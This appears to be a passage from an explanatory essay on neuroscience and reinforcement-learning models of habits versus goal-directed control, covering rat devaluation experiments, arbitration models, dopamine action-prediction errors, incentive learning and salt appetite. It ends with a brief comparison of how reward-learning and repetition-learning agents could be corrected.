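As in the maze, the earlier action starts to lose value one trial late. After three trials that gain the rat nothing, the learned value of pressing the lever is still half what it was. A tree search given the food's new value assigns pressing a value of 0 before the rat presses again.

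In an extinction test, no pellets are delivered, so r is 0 whether or not the rat still likes them. Rats that rely on caching should therefore press less as the test goes on, and to the same extent whether or not the pellets have made them ill. If rats rely on tree search, those that the pellets have made ill should press less than the others from the start of the test.

### Why an animal would not always plan

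With unlimited time and memory, tree search would be better than caching in every way. Daw, Niv and Dayan suppose that real animals must approximate, because they cannot examine every branch of a large tree, and that each step of the search adds some error to the answer. Reading a cached value requires no search, so it adds almost no error of this kind.

Caching also learns slowly from experience. A tree search can use one new fact about the food to re-evaluate every action that leads to it, so it is more accurate early in training, when the rat has little experience.

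The model gives control to whichever controller is less uncertain. Each controller keeps a probability distribution over an action's possible values, rather than a single value, and the variance of that distribution measures its uncertainty. If the tree search has the smaller variance for pressing the lever, the rat uses the tree search's estimate. Otherwise, it uses the cached one. The higher the value used for an action, the more likely the rat is to choose that action.

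Uncertainty here is different from risk. A rat that knows a lever delivers a reward half the time cannot predict whether the next press will be rewarded, but it is not uncertain about the lever's value. Both controllers also allow for changes in the task, so they give older observations less weight. Their uncertainty therefore never reaches zero, although it falls with practice.

An example with invented numbers shows how control can pass from the tree search to the cache. Suppose that after long training the cached value of each action has a variance of 0.012. The tree search has a variance of 0.006 from its limited experience, plus 0.004 for each step it looks ahead. Entering the magazine when food is there is one step from the reward, so the tree search has a variance of 0.010, which is lower than the cache's, and it keeps control. Pressing the lever is two steps away, which raises the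 tree search's variance to 0.014, so the cache takes over.

If the rat can also pull a chain, and each action earns a different food, the same amount of experience has to cover more actions and outcomes, so the rat knows less about each. This hurts caching more than tree search because caching uses experience less efficiently. The variance of the lever's estimated value might rise to 0.020 for caching but only to 0.017 for tree search. Tree search would then remain more accurate, as it is early in training, and the rat would stay goal-directed however long it trained.

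Daw, Niv and Dayan obtained all three results in their simulations. The simulated rat formed a habit of pressing a single lever after long training, but it stayed goal-directed when it had two actions with two outcomes, and its magazine entries stayed goal-directed throughout. In real rats, habits after long training on one lever are well documented, but the magazine result comes mainly from one experiment, where it reached significance only when the experimenters pooled healthy rats with brain-damaged ones. Rats may also treat the magazine differently for reasons unrelated to its distance from the reward, such as a tendency to approach places where food appears.

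The model also depends heavily on the error that each step of search adds. Daw, Niv and Dayan did not measure this error but included it to represent the limits on real planning. Without it, the tree search would always control lever pressing. If they are right, habits exist because planning is prone to error, and an agent that could plan with less error would have less reason to form them.

On this account, both controllers direct behavior toward the same rewards, and the cache takes over when it is likely to be the more accurate of the two. A habit is therefore not an irrational impulse that interferes with good judgment.

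Programs often combine the two kinds of control by searching a few steps ahead and then using a cached value for whatever lies beyond. Daw, Niv and Dayan kept the controllers separate to simplify their model, but they suggest that brains may combine them in the same way. Such an agent could foresee the immediate result of an action while still relying on an outdated value for what comes later.

### Speed against accuracy

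In the 2005 model, both controllers work out a value every time, and the animal uses the more certain one. If the tree search always runs, a practised rat should take as long to decide as a beginner. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that practised rats decide faster. Rats new to a maze often pause at a junction and look back and forth between the paths, as if considering each, and they do this less once they know the maze well.

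Keramati and colleagues propose that an animal plans only when planning is worth the time. The habitual system is fast and keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action. The goal-directed system is slow, but they assume for simplicity that its value estimates are always right. Before each choice, the animal compares the benefit it expects from knowing the actions' true values with the reward it could have earned in the time planning takes.

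A right answer is useful only if it changes the choice. Either an action that looked second-best turns out to be the best, or the action that looked best turns out to be worse than another. The expected benefit of finding out is called the value of perfect information, or VPI. The cost is the average reward per second, R, multiplied by the time that deliberation takes, τ, so the animal deliberates about an action when

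VPI > R × τ

For example, suppose that action A is worth about 10 and action B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. B's average is 8, so a rat acting from habit would choose A. If the rat stopped to find out B's true value, half the time it would discover that B is worth 12 and gain 2 by switching, and half the time it would gain nothing. The VPI for B is therefore 1. If deliberation takes two seconds and the rat gets an average reward of 0.2 a second, it loses 0.4 by stopping, which is less than the VPI, so it should deliberate. If food is plentiful and the rat gets 1 a second, it loses 2 by stopping, so it should go ahead with A.

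Practice makes the rat's estimates more precise. Once it has learned that B is worth either 7 or 9, nothing more it could learn about B would change its choice, so the VPI is zero and it acts out of habit. But if B is worth either 9 or 11, its average equals A's and the VPI is 0.5, which is still more than the 0.4 in reward the rat would lose by deliberating at the lower reward rate. Keramati and colleagues use this to explain why rats that can choose between two equally good rewards stay goal-directed after long training.

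In their simulations of the single lever, the agent was still goal-directed when they devalued the food after 40 trials, but habitual when they devalued it after 240. Its deliberation time had fallen to zero well before then. The habitual agent became goal-directed again later in the extinction test. With no food coming, its average reward fell, so it gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate. The length of an extinction test might therefore affect whether the experimenter finds a habit.

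Reaction times in people give the theory some support. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people had to discover which of two symbols meant that they should touch the screen. They took longer to start moving while they were working out the rule, and again after the experimenters reversed it. The movement itself took the same time throughout, which suggests that the extra time went into deciding. People also take longer to choose when they have more options, but not after a lot of practice. The model reproduces this too, although its delay grows in proportion to the number of options and people's delay grows more slowly.

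The two theories make different predictions about animals that choose between two actions after long training. Keramati and colleagues compare both with Dickinson's older theory about the link between effort and reward.

| After long training | Dickinson | Daw, Niv and Dayan | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
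| Two actions, different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of clearly unequal value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

When Keramati and colleagues published their theory, experiments in rats had already confirmed the two predictions that all three theories share. Nobody had yet tested the other two predictions with both actions available at once.

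The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that planning always gives the right answer. An animal new to a task knows too little to plan well, but in the model it still deliberates, because the decision to plan depends only on how uncertain the habitual system is. Keramati and colleagues reply that an animal can often learn a good deal about a new place just by looking. The assumption's one advantage is that the animal can decide quickly whether to plan, using only information the habitual system already has. If it had to plan to make that decision, it would save no time.

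The two theories are more similar than they look in the table. Daw, Niv and Dayan use error to represent all the drawbacks of planning together, while Keramati and colleagues single out the time planning takes and calculate that drawback directly. An animal could easily be sensitive to both error and time.

### The two-step task

Outcome devaluation gives only one or a few measurements per subject. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests people for planning on every trial. Participants first choose between two Tibetan characters. Each character usually leads to a different coloured screen, but 30% of the time it leads to the other character's screen. There they choose between two more options, each of which may pay money. Each option's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25% and 75%,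 so people have to keep learning.

Trials are informative when someone takes an unusual route and wins. Suppose the left character usually leads to the pink screen and the right one to the blue. A woman picks left, lands on blue by chance, and wins. If she repeats the choice that won, she will pick left again. If she uses her knowledge of the task, she will pick right, because blue is now more attractive and the right character is more likely to lead there.

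Suppose, for example, that both screens were worth 0.5 to her before the win, and that the win raises blue to 0.6. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and right is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so a planner should switch to right. After a win by the usual route, both methods lead her to repeat her choice.

Seventeen people each did 201 trials in a brain scanner, and as a group they used both kinds of control. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as simple reinforcement predicts, but this effect also depended on whether that choice had led where it usually did, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that took a weighted average of the model-based and model-free values. The median weight was 39% for the model-based values and 61% for the model-free ones. People varied a good deal, and only seven individually showed clear signs of both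 effects.

The weights are not a general measure of how much people plan. The experimenters had told participants that each character led mainly to one screen, though not which one, and that this would not change. According to the 2005 theory, the shifting chances of winning should also favour planning. Daw and colleagues found no sign that participants became more habitual during the session, so the task shows two influences acting together but not how a habit forms.

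The brain scans were more surprising because activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, matched a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions. Activity there is known to resemble a prediction error, and if a separate model-free system produces this signal, the signal should not reflect the structure of the task, even in people whose choices do. People whose choices were more model-based also tended to show more model-based activity there. The medial prefrontal cortex showed a similar but weaker pattern.

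This weakens the view that the two controllers work separately and compete only at the end. Daw and colleagues suggest that a world model might instead help train the model-free system. The planner would evaluate outcomes, and the model-free system would store the actions that the planner rated highly and repeat them later without further planning. Dyna, an algorithm for artificial systems, similarly trains a model-free learner on experience simulated by a world model. The agent would make no prediction when it used a stored response, even though planning had helped shape that response.

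The evidence for this is indirect. A scanner measures changes linked to blood flow, and in the striatum these may reflect signals arriving from the cortex as well as dopamine, so the model-based part of the activity might not have come from dopamine. In addition, the signal was in the ventral striatum rather than the dorsolateral region that rats need for habits, and the study found no sign of the division seen in the lesion experiments. Rats with damage to one system can still rely on the other, so the two must be at least partly separable, even if they normally exchange information.

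### Looking for an arbitrator

Daw and colleagues treated the balance between the two systems as fixed for each person. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014), studied what sets it from moment to moment. As Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* explains, people moved through a series of rooms on a screen, turning left or right at two points, to collect red, yellow or blue coins. Before each round they learned which colour they could exchange for money. Changing the colour works much like devaluation, because a room of blue coins becomes worthless if only red ones count. In some rounds every colour counted, which made it easier to rely on habit. The experimenters also varied how reliably each turn led to a particular room.

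Lee and colleagues compared several models with people's choices and brain activity. In the best-fitting model, an arbitrator tracks how far each system's recent predictions were from what happened, and gives more control to the system that has been more accurate. As in the 2005 model, control depends on expected accuracy, but the arbitrator can estimate accuracy from recent errors and can divide control between the systems instead of giving it all to one.

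Activity in two parts of the frontal lobe, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the signals that such an arbitrator would need. The connection between these regions and the posterior putamen, which the researchers link to habit, also changed according to which system was more reliable. They found no similar change in connections with regions involved in goal-directed learning. O'Doherty suggests that habit may be the default, and that the arbitrator makes people more goal-directed by suppressing it. If so, a person with a good plan could still fail to adjust to a change because the arbitrator had failed to suppress habit. But a missing effect in a brain scan is weak evidence that there is no connection, and O'Doherty presents the idea as still to be tested.

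Later work supports Lee and colleagues' location for the arbitration better than it supports the details. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) again found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex followed the reliability of both systems, and most closely that of whichever system was better at the time. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found activity in an overlapping region when people had to weigh advice from others against their own experience. The region may therefore compare sources of information in general, not just plans with habits.

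These are all correlations, and brain activity that tracks reliability may not be what decides between the systems. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) intervened directly. When they disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, people relied more on model-free control. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. This shows that the frontal lobe contributes to planning, but the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is a different region from the proposed arbitrator. People may also have planned less because the disruption made planning harder, not because an arbitrator had stopped working.

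Kim and colleagues also made the task more complex by giving people more options, and people planned more in response. The 2005 model would roughly predict this, since a caching system gets too little experience of each option when there are many. But when it was also hard to predict where an action would lead, people fell back on model-free control. A plan is then both difficult to work out and likely to be wrong, so an arbitrator that compares reliability would be unlikely to select it.

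## Is a habit the same thing as model-free learning?

A simulated rat that relies on cached values keeps pressing its lever until the food has been less rewarding than expected several times. This looks like a habit, but the cached value exists only because pressing was once rewarded, and the rule that sets it is designed to maximize reward. An older and simpler idea is that a habit is a response that grows stronger each time the animal makes it. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces both ideas to laws Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago. His law of effect, that rewarded actions become more likely, became a foundation of reinforcement learning. His less famous law of exercise holds that people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarding.

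### Strength without value

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned the older idea into a model in *Habits without values* (2019). In their account, taking an action in some situation directly strengthens the tendency to take it there again, and the outcome plays no part. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple version of the update. If H is the strength of a habit, from 0 to 1, then after each choice

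H(chosen action) ← H(chosen action) + α[1 − H(chosen action)]

H(other action) ← H(other action) + α[0 − H(other action)]

The strength of the chosen action moves part of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the others move part of the way towards 0. This is the same kind of rule as the one for cached values, but without a term for reward.

Suppose a rat presses a lever three times for food that it no longer wants, and α is one half. A cached value that started at 1 falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Each press raises a habit strength that started at 0.9, first to 0.95, then 0.975, then about 0.99.

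A controller like this cannot learn which actions are useful, so Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig pair it with a goal-directed controller that does track reward. The habit controller learns from every action the animal takes, including those the goal-directed controller chose. If the goal-directed controller keeps choosing the same useful action, that action becomes the habit.

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon learns that B is now better. The habit controller keeps favouring A long after the swap, and changes only after the agent has consistently chosen B. The model also reproduces the standard findings that habits strengthen with practice and survive outcome devaluation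 and contingency degradation.

Miller and colleagues suggest that model-based and model-free methods may both belong to the goal-directed system, since both estimate how much reward an action will bring. Habit would then be separate from both, rather than paired with model-free learning as it usually is. This would explain why brain scans from the two-step task showed model-based and model-free signals together in the ventral striatum. If both methods estimate value, there is less reason to expect their signals in different places.

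### Is it repetition or reward?

An ordinary extinction test can't distinguish the two accounts, because a habit of either kind should survive it. Their predictions differ when the animal keeps experiencing the devalued outcome. As The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains, relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change a habit that depends on value, but not one that depends on repetition.

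Even after long training, rats quickly press less if pressing delivers food they have come to dislike, which seems to favour the cached-value account. But *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) points out that damage to the brain network for goal-directed control weakens this effect, and the rats keep pressing even for food they won't eat. A separate model-free controller should have learned from the bad outcome without that network. The result fits better with a habit that cannot register it, so that the goal-directed system has to suppress the habit. This isn't decisive, though, since the damaged network may also supply the signal a model-free learner needs to register how bad the food is.

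Experiments on people can vary repetition and reward separately. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this in a preregistered study, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. The more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was in the test. This kind of habit was largely unrelated to measures of habit based on value.

More evidence comes from the mistakes people make. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people learning which of three keys went with each of several pictures. Each picture had two wrong keys, and anyone who learns from reward should avoid the one they have pressed more often. People did this when they had two or three pictures to learn and could remember what had happened. With six pictures, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that went up to six.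 Late in learning, in two of the datasets, they favoured the wrong key they had pressed more often.

The model that fitted best combined a fast but limited working memory with a slow process that strengthened the tendency to repeat whichever key the person had pressed, whether the feedback was "correct" or "incorrect". In simulations, the slow process performed at chance by itself. When working memory guided enough of the early choices to the right answer, the slow process repeated those choices and ended up behaving much like a reward learner. A researcher could easily mistake it for one in a task with two options, where only one mistake is possible.

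Collins does not rule out model-free learning, since a model with all three processes could still produce the pattern of errors, though it fitted less well. Each picture also appeared only 10 to 15 times in a block, so the slow process is a habit in Thorndike's sense, but nobody knows whether it is also what makes a rat ignore devaluation after weeks of training. There is also evidence for model-free learning. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, people attached value to features of their actions that had no bearing on reward, and kept doing so despite clear instructions, long experience and losing money. People therefore seem to learn from reward automatically, but it is unclear how much of what psychologists call habit comes from that learning.

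### A dopamine signal for movement

If repetition alone strengthens habits, the brain may need a signal, called an action prediction error, that compares what the animal did with what it was likely to do. In the update above, this error is the term in square brackets, which is 1 − H for the chosen action. It is large when the action is unexpected in that situation and shrinks towards zero as the action becomes routine.

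In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. It then had to go to a port on the left or the right for a reward, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. Mice that had lost the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum before training learned more slowly and never became as accurate. Losing only the dopamine neurons that supply this region had the same effect, although these mice moved between the ports as quickly as before.

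A fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine release. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording, and it hardly responded to reward or to the sounds themselves. This response to movement shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved could not explain most of the decline. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced more dopamine again. An unexpectedly large or small reward did not significantly change the response.

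All this is what an action prediction error should look like, but a signal could look like this without teaching the animal anything. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, just as the mouse left the central port on trials where the correct choice was on the opposite side. Over the session, the mice came to favour the side opposite the stimulation. They were not more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine was not simply pushing them into the movement. Triggering dopamine release later, when the mouse found out whether it would be rewarded, had no effect. The mice also did not prefer a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it did not work as a reward. Natural variation in dopamine also supported a teaching role, since a mouse was more likely to repeat its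 choice and follow a similar path after a larger burst.

Greenstreet and colleagues then built a model with one controller that learned from reward and another that learned from repetition. The second could not learn the task alone, because at first it had only random choices to repeat. Together, the two learned faster than the reward controller alone. Similarly, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum made no significant difference early in the mice's training, but it increasingly disrupted their choices once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

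The experiments provide good evidence that a dopamine signal can strengthen a response to a sound without carrying information about reward, but they don't show that habits need this signal. Greenstreet and colleagues did not report testing whether the mice would keep responding once the reward was made worthless, so the trained choices may or may not have been habits in the psychologists' sense. Also, most work on habits in rats concerns the dorsolateral striatum, and when the researchers recorded from the back of that region, just in front of the tail, they found responses to reward. They propose that action prediction errors train habits elsewhere in the striatum, but leave the question to future work.

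The evidence for the signal is not fully conclusive either. Dopamine activity drops below its usual level when an expected reward fails to arrive. In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, Nathaniel Daw, who co-developed the 2005 model, said that a similar drop when an animal withholds an expected action would make the case more conclusive. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who helped lead the study, replied that holding back a movement often involves tensing muscles, which might produce its own signal. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats, and nobody yet knows how the threat and action signals work together.

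If the proposal is right, it would help explain an older finding that rats that had lost most of the dopamine in their striatum failed to form a habit even after long training. That could mean habits depend on reward errors, since dopamine carries them, but the finding fits equally well if some dopamine carries action errors instead.

### Stored predictions

Other ways of choosing actions fall between planning and cached values. One of them, the successor representation, stores predictions about where the agent will end up. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as the number of visits the agent can expect to make to each future state, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there, then

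V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The agent stores M and R separately, so it can change one without changing the other. It learns M by much the same rule used to learn cached values, except that arrival at a state replaces reward.

In the maze from the first example, turning left and then right led to a box with 5 pellets, and turning right twice led to a box with 4. A program with a successor representation stores that a left turn at the first fork leads to the first box and a right turn leads to the second. When it finds the first box empty, it changes R for that box to zero. The left turn is now worth 0 and the right turn 4, so the program goes right on its next run, as a planner would.

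Now suppose the box still holds 5 pellets, but the experimenter blocks the corridor leading to it and shows the program the barrier. A planner would go right at once. The other program still has a stored prediction that turning left ends at the box, and that prediction won't change until it runs into the barrier. The program would also keep going left for 5 pellets if the box reached by going right and then left suddenly held 10, because its stored prediction for a right turn is based on turning right again at the second fork, as it always has.

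An agent of this kind would pass the outcome devaluation test without planning anything. Passing therefore shows that an agent's choices depend on what outcomes are now worth, but not that it works out the consequences when it chooses. To test for that, an experimenter has to change the routes to the rewards as well as the rewards themselves.

### Habits inside a plan

Balleine and Dezfouli question whether habits and goals compete. They suggest that practice joins separate movements, such as pressing the lever and going to the food tray, into a unit, or chunk. The goal-directed system can choose the chunk as a whole, and each movement then triggers the next. For example, someone who changed a password yesterday may intend to log in but type the old one.

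Part of their evidence comes from rats that learned to alternate between two actions, each of which earned a different food. The experimenters withheld food until the rats stopped responding, then gave them one of the foods free. The rats performed the action that usually came after that food. If the food had made them think of the action that earned it, they should have performed that one instead. Making the free food unattractive did not weaken this effect, so the food seems to have worked as a trigger rather than a goal. In a related experiment, when the experimenters devalued the food that the triggered action earned, the rats still chose that action but performed it less vigorously.

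Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a situation first brings an action to mind, as a habit would, and that the expected outcome then strengthens or blocks it. Habits cause errors because they are so fast that an action may be over before it has been evaluated. This could also explain why rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum go back to being goal-directed, since the slower system has time to act without the fast response.

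A habit can be a chunked sequence of actions and still be learned through repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* modelled a habit as a sequence of actions and found that people learned it through repetition alone. Practice made them faster and more accurate, and the gain in speed depended on whether the sequence matched their goal.

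### Algorithms and brain systems

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, warn researchers against assuming that the brain contains a part for each algorithm. A model-free learner can look like a planner if it has a good memory, or if it treats the same signal in two settings as two different situations. A planner can look model-free if it uses the wrong model, fails to update its goal or makes a mistake in its search. Some people follow rules that are neither model-free learning nor planning, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. An analysis that allows only those two categories will still place these people in one of them.

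The algorithms also don't divide neatly into model-free and model-based. A model-free learner may use knowledge of the world to decide which past choice to credit for a reward, or to learn from an option it didn't take, without planning ahead. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on the simplest model-free accounts. They used neural networks to fill in the parts of a learning model from a large set of human choices, and found that successful models needed several flexible memories of the past, not just a single running estimate of reward.

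None of this invalidates the lesion experiments, but they don't show which calculation each region performs. The evidence for cached values in the habit region is also weaker than the usual pairing of habits with model-free learning suggests.

### Two kinds of habit-driven system

For AI, the dispute means that "habit-driven" covers two kinds of system, neither of which predicts consequences. The first kind learns from reward errors and repeats what earned reward. The agent that ran past the coin was one of these, since reward during training had shaped its responses. The second kind repeats what it or someone else did before, without learning from reward errors. A program trained to copy recorded human actions is close to this, because training moves it towards the recorded action whether or not that action turned out well.

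Whether a system learns from reward or from repetition affects how people could correct it. For example, two delivery robots could both have learned to cut across a garden and still be learning as they work. If their owners penalise the shortcut, the robot that learns from reward will value it less with each trip. The penalty has no effect on the robot that learns from repetition, and each further trip strengthens its response. Its owners would have to make it take the road many times, until that became the routine.

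The two robots also pick up wrong goals in different ways. A badly chosen reward misleads the first robot directly. The second copies the mistakes of whatever chose its actions while the routine formed, which might be a person or a planner. In a system like the model of Greenstreet and colleagues, with a planner as the controller that learns from reward, engineers could correct the planner's goal and the robot might still cross the garden.

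## Where does a goal get its value, and when is that value out of date?

To pursue a goal sensibly, a rat needs some way of knowing what each outcome is currently worth to it. In a series of experiments, thirsty rats did not act on a preference for a drink over a dry pellet until they had tasted the drink while thirsty.

### Sugar water and thirst

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an earlier discovery by Dickinson and Dawson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which earned sugar water and the other food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and gave them an extinction test, in which neither action earned a reward. The rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had previously had both rewards while thirsty. The others worked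 no harder for sugar water than for pellets, even though a thirsty rat that knew what each action produced should have favoured sugar water.

All the rats had learned the same two actions, so the ones that showed no preference probably also knew which action earned which reward. But they did not know that sugar water is especially good when they were thirsty. They had missed what psychologists call incentive learning, which is learning what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state.

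Lopez and colleagues tested whether rats also need this experience when they become less thirsty. Over six days, 32 rats alternated daily between being thirsty and having free access to water. Half of them tried a flavoured drink on the thirsty days and half on the other days. All then learned to press a lever for that drink while thirsty. Before the extinction test, half of each group had free access to water again. The table gives presses in the test as a percentage of presses in the last training session.

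| First tried the drink when | Thirsty in the test | Not thirsty in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed the lever less only if they had already tried the drink while not thirsty. The others pressed as much as in training. In another experiment, the lever and the chain earned different drinks, and each rat had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty. A general loss of energy would have affected both actions.

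Hunger works the same way. Balleine found that rats trained while hungry kept pressing for pellets when full, unless they had previously eaten those pellets while full. Likewise, rats trained while well fed do not immediately press more when they become hungry, according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*.

So a rat that keeps pressing a lever after its appetite changes may be pursuing a goal whose value is out of date, rather than acting out of habit. The usual satiety test largely avoids this problem because the rat fills up on the reward itself and so learns how unappealing it has become, which it would not learn by filling up on other food.

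The two explanations are easy to confuse. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) found that after long training, rats kept pressing when full, even if they had recently eaten the pellets in that state. Although this looks like a habit, it depended on how much experience the rats had of the pellets while hungry, not on how much they had practised pressing. They did press less after more opportunity to eat the pellets while full. The rats had so much evidence that the pellets were good that they needed more experience to learn that the pellets were worth less when they were full.

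### The lever and the flap

In Balleine's experiment, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain to learn how people might control the motivations of future AI systems, points out in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that the two actions gave different results. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but did not go on to open the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Neither group had eaten the pellets in its new state. The same rat could therefore act on the food's old value at the lever and on its current value at the flap.

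The difference seems to depend on how close each action is to the food. When Balleine and others removed the flap, lever pressing changed as soon as the rats' hunger did. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, then tested the idea using sickness. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the sequence earned them sugar water, half immediately received a nausea-inducing injection. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar water.

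In the next day's extinction test, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first just as often. In another experiment, every rat fell ill after the sugar water, and half of them then tasted it again. This reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. The first action, which was further from the reward, changed only after the rats had discovered that they now disliked the sugar water.

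Rescorla, however, found that a single bout of illness made rats work less for a food even though they had not tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues reply that his apparatus had no flap, so pressing the lever was closer to eating. This explanation fits their theory, but they offered it after seeing his result.

Byrnes retells a story about Dickinson's holiday in Sicily that shows the same effect in a person. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off for the stalls to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. His plan was sensible, but it relied on the value watermelon had for him before he was sick.

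### A sudden taste for salt

Rats do not always need to taste something again before its value to them changes. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats to associate a lever with a disgusting taste. Whenever the lever slid into the chamber, accompanied by a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Pressing the lever had no effect on the salt. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water in the same way, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

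The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the lever appeared without salt, and the rats went to it the first time they saw it, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

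Later that day the rats received the salt solution again, and this time they licked their lips and paws as they would for something sweet. But they had approached the lever before they could learn that they would like the salt. Five days after the test, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less. Twelve rats is a small sample, but nearly all of them changed in the same way, and the change was very large.

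An earlier study, *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), found a similar effect with places. Rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. With no drinks present, salt-deprived rats preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt water, and other rats preferred the one where they had drunk plain water. When the experimenters reversed which rats were deprived, the preferences reversed too.

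A cached value cannot explain why the rats approached the lever, because every experience that formed that value was unpleasant. A planner that gets its values from memory would also have stayed away, because it would correctly predict that salt was coming but remember that salt was disgusting.

### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

Peter Dayan and Kent Berridge, who helped run the salt experiment, explain it by separating what the rat expects from how much the rat wants it. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014), they propose that the lever makes the rat expect a salty taste in particular, rather than just something bad. The state of the rat's body then determines what that taste is worth. If T(s, s′) is the probability that situation s leads to situation s′, and r(s, m) is what situation s is worth in bodily state m, then

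V(s, m) = r(s, m) + Σ T(s, s′) × r(s′, m) + …

The sum covers the situations that could come next, and the dots stand for later steps. Suppose the lever itself is worth nothing and always leads to salt, which is worth −4 to a rat with enough sodium and 3 to a rat that needs it. The lever's value then goes from −4 to 3 as soon as the rat needs salt. T stays the same because the rat has learned nothing new about what the lever leads to.

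In terms of the same equation, the thirsty rats had no values for r when m was thirst. Suppose that sugar water and pellets are each worth 5 to a hungry rat, but that sugar water is worth 8 and pellets 1 to a thirsty one. A rat that has tasted neither while thirsty knows what the lever and the chain produce, but it may go on using 5 for both and so have no reason to prefer either.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that animals choosing between actions rely on remembered experience of an outcome, while their reactions to a signal can draw directly on the state of the body. They don't offer a complete algorithm for this. The nearest thing is a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adjusts a stored value by a factor κ representing the current state of the brain and body:

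Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

In the state in which the animal learned the value, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the stored value doesn't change. If the stored value r is −2, nothing further follows and κ rises to 1,000, the new value is −2 + 3, or 1, using base-ten logarithms. This calculation describes the switch from avoidance to approach but doesn't explain it. As Dayan and Berridge point out, the brain has to know that this lever predicts salt to apply the right κ to it, and a cached value doesn't contain that information.

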